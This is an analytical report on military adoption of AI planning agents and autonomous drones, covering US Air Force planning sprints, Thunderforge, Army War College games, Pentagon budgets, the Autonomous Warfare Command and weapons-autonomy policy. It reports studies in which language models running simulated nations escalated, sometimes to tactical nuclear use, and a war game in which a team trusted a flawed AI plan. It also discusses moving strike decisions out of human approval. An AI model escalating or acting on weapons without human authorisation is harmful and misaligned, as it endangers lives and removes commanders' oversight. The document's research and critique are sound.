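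The winning software's developers had put all the data into a standard form, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the program could use. The other tools apparently had no such help. The software's recorded time of one minute doesn't include that work. In a war, a person or a program would have to keep doing it, because new reports arrive every few minutes in different formats and some contradict each other.

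In the second sprint, the tools missed factors such as bad weather. The simulation for the third sprint could not fully include weather, so human organisers announced closed airfields and delays. The third sprint's results therefore don't show whether the software had learned to choose the right sensor for a cloudy day.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the output was "about 80% solutions" and made a good foundation. This is compatible with a 97% viability score, because a plan can get every jet to a runway and still need an experienced officer to improve it. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce, but that none of the tools was ready for real planning staffs to use.

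Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would save 7% of the total time. The real steps surely differ in length, but software has to take over many of them before a headquarters becomes much faster.

Errors can also build up from step to step. Suppose software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97% of the time, and never caught its earlier mistakes. It would finish without an error in about 67% of cases. It would do better if it checked its own work, or if an officer reviewed the results at two or three points.

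The Air Force then tested several tools together in MASH, a two-week experiment in May 2026 in which different companies' programs worked within the same model (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). ExecutiveGov quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way but that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes" in speed.

Another sprint used a government-owned program that lets competing companies' tools plug into one system. Its scenarios included mid-exercise changes to the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These trials are closer to real staff work than the 2025 ones. Henley's article gives no scores for them, and they are harder to score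 because a plan for a problem with no perfect answer can't simply be valid or invalid.

### Thunderforge and the 36 percent

The Nellis tools dealt with problems that last minutes or hours, whereas Thunderforge is for the plans that a regional headquarters prepares for a whole war. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge in March 2025 and is developing it with Scale AI, a Californian company. They told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run war games of alternative courses of action.

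A planner gives Thunderforge a draft plan, and several AI agents examine it at once, each from the point of view of a different part of the armed forces, to look for weaknesses people have missed. US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, tried some of this at a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. US European Command is the other early user.

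People often quote a test of Thunderforge in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that relays the figure from Breaking Defense, attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization." The same item promotes an eBook from Scale AI, which advertises the book on Defense One's website under the title *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The figure therefore reached the public through the company that sells the software. Neither page identifies the testers or graders, or gives the number of teams or how long they worked.

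The advertisement also overstates the result. The test measured mission analysis, the early stage in which a staff reads its orders and works out its tasks, available forces and limits. The advertisement claims a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". If a plan takes 50 hours, including 15 for mission analysis (invented figures), cutting mission analysis by 36% saves 5.4 hours, or about 11% of the total.

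A gain of 36% in one stage is quite believable, partly because it is so much smaller than the numbers from Nellis. It also fits with a small test published in Small Wars Journal. Fourteen students took about five hours to do a mission analysis by hand, while two students using AI agents, which ran on GPT-4.1-class models, took two hours. The difference in labour was much larger, at 70 hours against four. The agents also wrote clearer and shorter problem statements than the people did. The AI team spent half of its time setting up the agents, which a permanent staff would not have to repeat for each plan.

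But two teams are too few to separate the effect of the software from the ability of the students. The test suggests that AI may shorten planning by only a few hours but free most of the people who used to do it.

In *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper written to interest European governments in such systems, Scale AI argues that the main near-term benefit is better war-gaming rather than faster paperwork. A computer simulation of a campaign takes specialists days or weeks to set up and run, so staffs tend to drop it first in a crisis. With agents, a planner could ask in plain language what happens if a port closes. The agents would run the simulation, read the result, change one assumption and run it again, thousands of times if necessary.

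This testing could improve planning more than any time saved, because most plans now get little of it. But if the simulation gives the enemy 20 air-defence missiles when it has 60, all ten thousand runs will repeat the mistake, and the commander will see a very precise but wrong probability of success. The company leaves "operational evidence" for its claims to later papers.

### What the Army War College found

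The US Army War College got much less encouraging results when it tested language models in war games with officers training for the staff of a theatre army, the headquarters for army forces in a region. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that a game with US Army Northern Command staff found the models unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography, and at retaining information that no longer fitted into the text they could process at once. They argue that using an agent is a poor idea when its model fails at such basic tasks, because the agent has to carry out long strings of them unsupervised.

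All three faults would matter to the brigade on the river, but agents can work around them in ways a chatbot alone cannot.

| Fault | What it could do to the brigade's plan | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Sends twelve drones when only nine have enough battery for the trip | The agent passes the sum to ordinary software |
| Spatial reasoning | Parks the drone crews behind a ridge that blocks their radio signal | The agent queries a mapping program |
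| Long memory | On the third day, uses a road that scouts reported mined on the first | The agent stores reports in a database and looks them up |

Scale AI lists the same kinds of remedy among the features of an agent, which can query databases, call specialised programs and keep track of changing assumptions over days or weeks. Models have also improved since the Northern Command game, which took place by mid-2025. Wilcox and Metcalf don't name the model it used, but a second game that July used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Today's models are far better at mathematics and can work with far more text, so the findings on calculation and memory are probably the most out of date.

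The evidence supports only "probably", because the college has apparently not published a repeat of the games with newer models. There is also no standard test that a general could consult instead. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* criticizes the Pentagon for having guidelines for testing AI but no active collection of benchmarks for military tasks. Without such benchmarks, nobody knows whether a new model with excellent scores in mathematics and programming would put the drone crews behind the ridge.

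In the July game, on a war in the Pacific, one team trusted a flawed AI plan, a problem that a better model won't necessarily solve. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had initially discouraged the players from using it, but they asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team took half an hour to notice, and even then one player objected that "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

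Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, in which the first proposal people see shapes what they think of afterwards. It is more than automation bias, since the players eventually caught the mistake. An anchored team may correct the details of the machine's plan without ever considering a different one. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest thinking about the problem before asking the software. This is sensible, but it uses up some of the time the software saves, and a staff in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

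Anchoring also complicates Lieutenant Nguyen's praise for a good starting point. Starting from an AI draft that is 80% right saves a lot of work, but a staff that starts from one with the wrong basic idea may be worse off than a staff with a blank page. The Nellis figures don't separate these cases, because a plan built on the wrong idea can still be viable.

Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that language models can't handle unprecedented situations at all, because they only extend patterns in their training data. Their example is an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack in which the AI never brought up Taiwan. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since the students hadn't thought of Taiwan either and the scenario didn't mention it. One model's omission in one exercise doesn't establish a limit on all language models, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves describe their evidence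 as anecdotal.

### Language models as heads of state

In the same exercise, the students' final policy towards China was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Researchers have looked for this aggressive tendency in simulations where language models run whole countries with no people involved.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model in each run. Each turn stood for a day, and each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and they often fell into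 arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

Those models are now outdated, but newer ones have not been peaceful either. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way or surrender.

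The models in Payne's games also bluffed and reasoned about what the opponent believed, which took some skill, so their escalation is hard to dismiss as confusion. But they may have treated the scenario as a game to win, in which nobody really died. The two experiments show that a capable, well-trained model can still resort to nuclear weapons when put in charge of a simulated country. They don't show whether people would have done better, because neither had human leaders play the same scenarios.

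A staff agent at a brigade has a different job. It proposes ways to carry out a mission the commander has given it, and it can't start or end a war or choose to use nuclear weapons. Its errors are more likely to concern batteries and bridges than a country's survival. The 95% figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how often an agent would recommend an unwise attack on the howitzer.

An AI model that tends to propose forceful options could omit the option of waiting from a commander's list. The omission would be hard to notice because each option on the list might be sound.

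In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when play was open-ended but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline. A headquarters has deadlines every day, so an army that tests its agents in calm conditions might learn little about how they behave on the first night of a war. Testers could easily check for this by giving an agent the same tactical problem a hundred times, with and without a time limit, and counting how often it proposes an attack.

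### A smaller headquarters

If software takes over some of the drafting, a headquarters may need fewer people. To decide which people to keep, Richards and Arrington propose distinguishing staff who produce information from those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. They want AI to shrink the first group and leave the second largely intact.

Their main example is the running estimate, a staff section's constantly updated judgement of the situation in its own field. In the brigade, the logistics officer might estimate that there are 140 drones in store, that 60 more are due on Thursday, and that the brigade can keep up its current rate of attack for five days. Software can count the drones and update the figures after every strike. A person still has to tell the operations officer that Thursday's delivery looks doubtful and that tomorrow's attack should be smaller, and has to take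 the blame if that advice is wrong.

A smaller headquarters is also easier to hide. It needs fewer vehicles and sends fewer radio signals for the enemy to detect, and its staff can spread out more easily. On a battlefield full of reconnaissance drones, this may matter more than the saving in salaries.

Cutting a headquarters' staff because software can do their work leaves it without reserves. Suppose software lets four analysts in an intelligence section do the work of twelve, and the other eight are cut. If jamming cuts the connection to the software, the four have to do all that work by hand. If a strike then wounds two of them, the section loses half its people, where before it would have lost a sixth. Richards and Arrington see this danger and would not cut staff at every headquarters at once. They want the Pentagon to choose one as a testbed for different designs.

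Their proposal also assumes that an officer can judge an estimate without having produced it. The War College game gives some reason to doubt this, because players who received a finished plan were slow to see what was wrong with it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that staff officers have to "own" a problem and should stop using the machine whenever it erodes their understanding of the plan. A logistics officer who has counted drones for a year knows which depot exaggerates its count, but a successor who has only read the software's estimates might not. The pilot headquarters should run long enough to show whether this happens.

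The CSIS study of AI-assisted staffs, published in July 2025, also favours smaller staffs. It compared three designs, called Networked, Relational and Adaptive, on three missions taken from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a landing. The Adaptive staff, a small one built around constant feedback, scored highest in every scenario and held up best when the enemy attacked its networks. Smaller staffs of this kind also produced more viable options than large traditional ones, and did so faster.

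All three designs used AI, so the ranking shows which kind of AI-assisted staff the researchers judged best. It is weaker evidence that such a staff would beat a good conventional one in a war. The designs were also concepts, and no commander had to make one work with the officers and computers available.

The study's backers had an interest in the result. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose job is to spread AI through the armed forces, supported it. One of the two authors, Matthew Strohmeyer, is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare and strategy. CSIS discloses both facts, and neither makes the result wrong. But Scale AI also supplied the system in the July War College game and is the company behind Thunderforge and its 36% figure, so a surprising amount of the public evidence on AI staff officers involves one seller. The War College deserves credit for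 publishing the Donovan failure.

In a January 2026 report, two of the company's executives wrote that existing language tools mostly help "clever junior staffers" to summarise emails or draft memos and can't carry out complex tasks, according to The Washington Times (2026). The company has a reason to criticise existing tools because it is selling an alternative. Still, it gave this assessment less than a year before Petraeus promised AI staff officers by 2030.

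### Drafting plans and directing forces

None of these experiments meets the test for the claim about staff work, because none was a real operation. But they suggest that some headquarters is likely to meet it before the end of 2030. Officers can check the agent's work under the test, so the agent only has to produce drafts that take less time to correct than to write. Tools that developers built in two weeks in 2025 could nearly do this on prepared problems, and the models have improved since.

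The largest headquarters are also testing the software in the settings where they would use it. Two of the main American commands have Thunderforge. NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August 2026, after its headquarters had used it in exercises, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The Army has brought COA-GPT, a tool that generates and compares plans, to its largest experiment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

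The main obstacles are getting new software approved for classified networks, which can take months, and putting the data in order. Four years should be enough for at least one headquarters to do both. An agent could meet the test and still fall short of what "AI staff officer" implies, because human staff officers also argue with each other, notice when a colleague can't handle his job, and defend the plan to the general.

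An AI agent that drafts orders for an officer to sign is doing staff work, but the same program would be directing weapons if it sent those orders unless an officer objected in time. Success at drafting could therefore lead quickly to the command network described in the fourth claim, but it is not evidence that an army should allow one.

Scale AI would not let AI agents take irreversible actions without human approval. In *The Agentic Coalition*, it would let agents move a surveillance drone, rank alerts or draft courses of action in the near term, but it calls explicit human authorisation an "immutable requirement" for strikes. But on its website, Scale AI presents the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as a key theme in its thinking on agentic warfare. The two positions are compatible only if that move never extends to strikes.

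The second Nellis sprint is the most relevant to that step because it tested matching weapons to targets, which a command network would do. In the case Henley described, 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid. An officer checking them would lose some time on the other 30%, but without that check, nearly one order in three would have sent the wrong weapon or one that couldn't do the job. Even at the third sprint's score of 97%, a network working at the pace of the Iran campaign would issue about ten unworkable orders a day. That score also wouldn't count a workable plan to strike a school as an error.

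## Budgets, organisations and the time needed to field autonomous forces

An army must buy a tool that drafts a good plan in a minute, put it on a secure network and train officers to work with it before the tool is of any use. Drones require the same steps, as well as factories, spare batteries and a decision about which unit they belong to. In 2026 the United States set out to do these things on a huge scale. Its plans so far suggest that money is a smaller obstacle to Petraeus's forecast than the time needed to turn equipment into working units.

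### The request and what Congress did with it

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. That was about 242 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. Including all other budget lines for drones and defences against them, the request totalled nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog.

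The number of drones the money would buy depends heavily on the price of each one. The Switchblade, a small American drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target, costs about $100,000, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. At that price, $54.6 billion would buy 546,000 drones. At $1,000, which is more than most expendable drones cost in Ukraine, it would buy over 54 million. The Pentagon will buy neither number, because it also has to pay for software, larger machines and spare parts.

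Congress may not provide most of the money. The administration planned to fund much of its extra defence spending through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Reconciliation provides money once, while ordinary appropriations come up for renewal every year. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that in June Senate appropriators already doubted another reconciliation bill would pass.

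The Senate Appropriations Committee has since included much less in its own bill. The summary in the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, or 5.5% of the request, and $6.2 billion for all drone and counter-drone work. The bill is not yet law, and a reconciliation bill could still add funding.

The committee objects more to the method of funding than to drones. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they can expect orders every year, and that one-time money doesn't let them expect this. The committee adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's money. At that pace, about $27 billion of the $54.6 billion would still be uncommitted after a year.

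Even the committee's $3 billion is 13 times what the group had before. It is also far more than the Pentagon would need to fulfil the claim about groups of machines, which requires only one unit of thirty or more. Thirty Switchblades would cost $3 million. A smaller budget would make it harder to equip the whole force with autonomous drones, but it would not stop the Pentagon from creating the first such unit.

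### Two percent for doctrine

Petraeus and Flanagan criticised the request in May in an opinion article for The Hill, "The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake". They want the Pentagon to invest in autonomous warfare, but they object that less than 2% of the money would go to doctrine and integration, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). Doctrine is an armed force's written guidance on how to fight. Integration means fitting new equipment into existing units, so that troops can operate and repair it and intelligence officers can use the images it collects.

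Their main example is the Predator, the large armed drone that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. Each aircraft needed about 150 people to support it, and the Air Force took years to build the system that trained them. At that ratio, a hundred drones would need 15,000 people. Smaller and more autonomous machines should need far fewer people each, but an army that buys them by the hundred thousand could still run short of trained people.

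They want Congress to "fence" at least 5% of the money for doctrine, training and force design, so the Pentagon could not spend it on anything else.

| Total for the group | Under 2% | At least 5% | Minimum increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: $54.6 billion | Under $1.09 billion | $2.73 billion | $1.64 billion |
| Senate committee's addition: $3 billion | Under $60 million | $150 million | $90 million |

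A percentage is a crude measure. Two percent of the full request is nearly five times the group's entire budget for the previous year, so the Pentagon could spend less than 2% on doctrine and still spend much more than it ever had. Under the Senate bill, 5% would yield only $150 million, but writing a manual takes the same number of officers whether the Pentagon buys a thousand drones or a million. Training is the expensive part, because units need ranges and drones they can afford to crash, and its cost rises with the size of the force.

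A fence also guarantees only that the Pentagon spends the $2.7 billion, not that the spending is useful. Another of Petraeus and Flanagan's proposals would partly address this by requiring regular reports on how long a lesson from operations takes to reach doctrine, training and procurement. These reports would measure the result they care about. The Senate committee likewise criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in US training and doctrine.

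### Autonomous Warfare Command

Responsibility for American drones is scattered among the services and a growing number of special offices. The Department of War memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* acknowledges that the country "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale" while its adversaries build millions of drones a year. In April 2026, US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, created its own regional headquarters for autonomous warfare, announced in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

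Five months later, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico on 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a much bigger command with the same name, a national Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In April he had spoken only of a "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing one. In June, senators had proposed a full command under a four-star general in a version of the annual defence policy bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

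The difference matters because the Army, Navy and other US services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands such as Central Command use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" so that it could also buy equipment and shape training, much as US Special Operations Command does. Only Congress can grant the full set of these powers.

Owen West and Max Strasiser are building the Autonomous Warfare Command through a team called Project Agincourt. West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, is chief executive, and Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, is his deputy. They set out their deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

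| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the proposed powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can do part of its job |

West and Strasiser also wrote that if Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Some headquarters will therefore probably open on time, but it might have to borrow its powers from other parts of the Pentagon. Its funding is less certain, because the start-up money is supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

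The plan also creates more headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth said in October that each service will set up a component of the new command. The Army had already created its own autonomy command, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). Components are normal in the American system, and somebody in each service has to supply the people and machines. But the new command will start with half a dozen offices that have overlapping titles, although it is meant to end duplication.

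In October, Petraeus praised the command but called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change" well beyond it (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*). He had made a similar case to the House of Lords a month before Hegseth's announcement, saying that the first priority was a new concept of warfare, because only then could anyone work out which institutions to change. He also expected "powerful institutional, industrial, and legislative constituencies" to resist, the UK Defence Journal reported.

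Project Agincourt is proceeding in a different order. In an open letter on 21 October, West and Strasiser said they would measure success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution that can be produced in quantity, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This is a better measure than completed paperwork, but the command could score well by delivering drones within weeks to a brigade that doesn't know how to combine them with its artillery. The milestones Vincent lists include careers in robotics, which are part of what Petraeus wants, but no new doctrine.

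### Replicator

The Pentagon recently tried to field drones quickly and fell well short of its goal. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, promising "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, Steckler writes, the program had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told him that bureaucracy was a large part of the problem. The programme had no budget line of its own, because its leaders thought they could move faster by using money the services already had. But the services insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slow. A committee from the different branches chose the aircraft, and some of the officers on it may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one responsible for the aircraft and the other for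 the munition.

Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing and inadequate testing. The Switchblade struggled in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Replicator came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Petraeus and Flanagan fear the Pentagon will repeat that mistake with a much larger budget.

The shortfall is good evidence against large American promises with short deadlines, but weaker evidence against the claim about groups of machines, because a few hundred drones are enough for several units of thirty. Replicator lacked the coordination software and trained soldiers needed to use the drones as a group.

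Delay is not inevitable. The small firm SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. But copying a proven design saved time, and the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that a person has chosen. The quick delivery of LUCAS does not show that the Pentagon could as quickly field a drone that picks its own targets.

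### Eight bottlenecks

Replicator is one of many cases in Steckler's study, which uses drones to explain why the US military will be slow to adopt AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups and asks which a total war against an equal opponent would remove.

| Bottleneck | Example | Effect of a total war |
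|---|---|---|
| Technology | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army spent a decade pairing helicopters with a drone that units were leaving at home | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed one small drone | Much faster decisions |
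| Politics | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of an old surveillance drone | Among the first obstacles to fall |
| Industry | US drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | More output, but missing components stay missing |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter flew a year after its contract but took six more years to win clearance | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
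| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots have waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

The Army's helicopter-drone programme shows how long a bad idea can last. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that paired Apache attack helicopters with drones raised its success rate from 80% to as much as 95%, according to a colonel who commanded there. The Army later tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an older drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in winds that an Apache could handle. Some units stopped taking it on deployments, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. Soldiers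 had few people to tell that the drones were useless, and little to gain by reporting it.

The same could happen to AI staff officers. A general can order every headquarters to use an agent, and every headquarters can report that it does, while the officers write their plans as before. This is partly why the test for staff work is whether a headquarters relies on the software. Outsiders should also treat reports of use with some suspicion.

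In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. With less testing, drones may reach units sooner, but soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust. Units can do their own testing of drones that cost a few hundred dollars and throw away those that fail. That doesn't work for weapons that choose targets, because their worst failure is hitting the wrong people.

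Steckler's clearance times also give real figures for the approval step in the argument from machine speed. Pilots reported waits of five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. In the hypothetical example of the howitzer in the wood, approval took five minutes, or 8% of the total time. An hour's wait would raise that share to 52%. But the delay in Afghanistan came largely from stricter rules, which a commander who wanted faster strikes could relax without buying any software.

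Steckler expects the Army to have many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones, because a big aircraft can carry the sensors, computers and batteries that autonomy needs. The Army wants to produce and buy millions of drones within two or three years, so even a small autonomous share could be a lot of machines. Ukraine's pilot training supports his caution about the cheap ones. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, which would make little sense if it expected small drones to stop needing pilots very soon.

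Headquarters software avoids several of these bottlenecks. It needs no rare earths or launch catapults, and Maven had more than 100,000 users before the new command had a commander. Breaking Defense reported that the agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network project will range "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The project is therefore relevant to the claims about both staff work and command networks.

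But agents that work on military plans need computers approved for classified data, and an agent that runs a simulation thousands of times uses far more computing than a chatbot answering an officer's question. The Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure" to ease the shortage of computing capacity. Congress had not approved the money when Steckler wrote in August, and even with funding, data centres take years to build. Limited grid capacity and local opposition have stalled some American projects. A few favoured headquarters can probably get enough capacity by 2030, and the test for staff work needs only one headquarters, but giving every brigade a set of AI staff agents is a much larger undertaking.

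### A timetable to the end of 2030

Petraeus's 2030 date leaves little time to write doctrine, change training courses and form units in sequence. If work on doctrine for autonomous formations starts when the new command opens on 1 October 2027, and the doctrine takes at least 15 months to write and agree among the services, it would be ready in January 2029 at the earliest. If military schools then need six months to change their courses, and the first unit needs another year to form and train, that unit would be ready in July 2030 at the earliest. All three durations are assumptions.

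| Case | Doctrine or guidance ready | Courses changed | First unit trained | Margin before the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing starts when the command opens | January 2029 | July 2029 | July 2030 | 6 months |
| Writing starts in January 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 | October 2029 | 15 months |
| Command issues interim guidance three months after opening | January 2028 | July 2028 | July 2029 | 18 months |
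| Command opens a year late | January 2030 | July 2030 | July 2031 | 6 months too late |

Interim guidance would help most. The command could publish twenty pages on how to organise and control a group of drones, have one unit try the guidance, and correct it after each exercise. This would also suit the subject better than a manual that takes 15 months to write, which will have to keep to principles if a technique can become obsolete within a week, as Petraeus and Flanagan argue. However, a unit could learn habits from a bad first draft, and the Army could defend them for a decade, as it did with the Shadow.

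The steps can also overlap. Instructors can start teaching before a manual is approved, and a unit can start training with the drones it has. The timetable is therefore a better guide to when autonomous formations could become a normal part of the US military than to when the first one could appear. An experimental unit of thirty machines could meet the test for groups years earlier, provided the Pentagon put it into service and let outsiders watch an exercise.

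War could speed up these changes, though recent American wars are a mixed precedent. Petraeus told the Lords that the Army and Marine Corps wrote new counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 and changed their training, education and purchasing along with it. Those reforms came three years after the invasion of Iraq, and he considers them modest compared with what is needed now. Steckler points out that the services did not seriously begin on the doctrine for several years, and that delays in sending mine-resistant vehicles led to hundreds of deaths. In both cases, much of the delay came before anyone accepted that the old way was failing.

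Training takes time even when an army is desperate. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and the first ones arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months, and lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error, before it could use them consistently. Learning to fly a small drone is much easier than learning to fly a fighter jet, but nobody yet teaches at scale how to command several dozen drones that divide tasks among themselves.

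A lack of funding or legal authority could use up the whole margin in the schedule. If the reconciliation bill fails and Congress doesn't grant the new powers, the command might open on time but spend its first year negotiating with the services over people and equipment, which would have much the same effect as opening a year late.

None of these American plans aims to build the command network described in the fourth claim. The money and the new command would supply many of its parts, including drones, communications and trained crews, but an army could use all of them and still require an officer to approve every target.

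### Britain, China and the armies already at war

Petraeus's forecast is about armies in general, so it could come true while the United States is still debating its budget. He told the House of Lords that Britain could become the first major Western country to organise its defence around the methods Ukraine has developed, the UK Defence Journal reported. His reasons were that Britain had recognised the threat from Russia early and supported Ukraine steadily, and that its defence plans already prioritise autonomous systems, AI and faster purchasing. He admitted that Britain has serious economic and fiscal constraints.

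This argument, made to British legislators, is rather generous, because good political judgement about Russia is weak evidence that a defence ministry can deliver software on time. However, Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a 2027 target for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. Like Delta and Maven, such a network would not determine who approves a strike.

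The British Army's small size might help, because reorganising a few brigades is easier than reorganising the US Army. A British brigade with a drone company and a good planning agent could satisfy the test for groups in an exercise, but the test for staff work would also require a real operation.

China has a great industrial advantage. Its companies hold about 90% of the US commercial drone market and more than 80% of the world's, according to Steckler, and China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. American law limits the use of Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". China can make drones so cheaply that it can afford to lose a great many while learning how to use them.

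China's manufacturing capacity is not evidence of how advanced its command software is. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network uses AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's systems and combues forces from different services to strike them. That is close to the network Petraeus described to CNBC. But the description comes from a rival and covers what Chinese planners want, which may be far from what their officers can use. China is also reportedly training soldiers to fool enemy AI by corrupting its data, so its commanders presumably know that an enemy would try to do the same to their network.

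China would also have difficulty meeting the forecast's tests for single weapons and for command networks, because both require combat and its forces are not fighting a war. It could demonstrate an autonomous formation at an exercise, but it would have to let outsiders see enough to tell a coordinated group from a pre-programmed display. A war over Taiwan before 2031 would put Chinese forces in combat, and might push both sides to remove human approval faster than either now plans.

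Russia and Ukraine can already test autonomous weapons in combat, without waiting for a new war or creating a new command. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one to two years to as little as two weeks. At that pace, it could complete a hundred approval cycles before the end of 2030, while the Pentagon might complete one edition of a manual in the same period.

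## Rules on who may decide to fire

So far, law and policy give militaries wide discretion to let machines choose what to attack. US policy does not require a person to approve each strike, the law of war does not mention autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Ukraine's two-week approvals cover only whether a drone works well enough to use.

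### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a certain model.

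| Method of attack | Category | Needs senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers an explosive drone into the howitzer | Manually guided, so outside the directive | No |
| A pilot marks the howitzer and software finishes the flight | Semi-autonomous | No |
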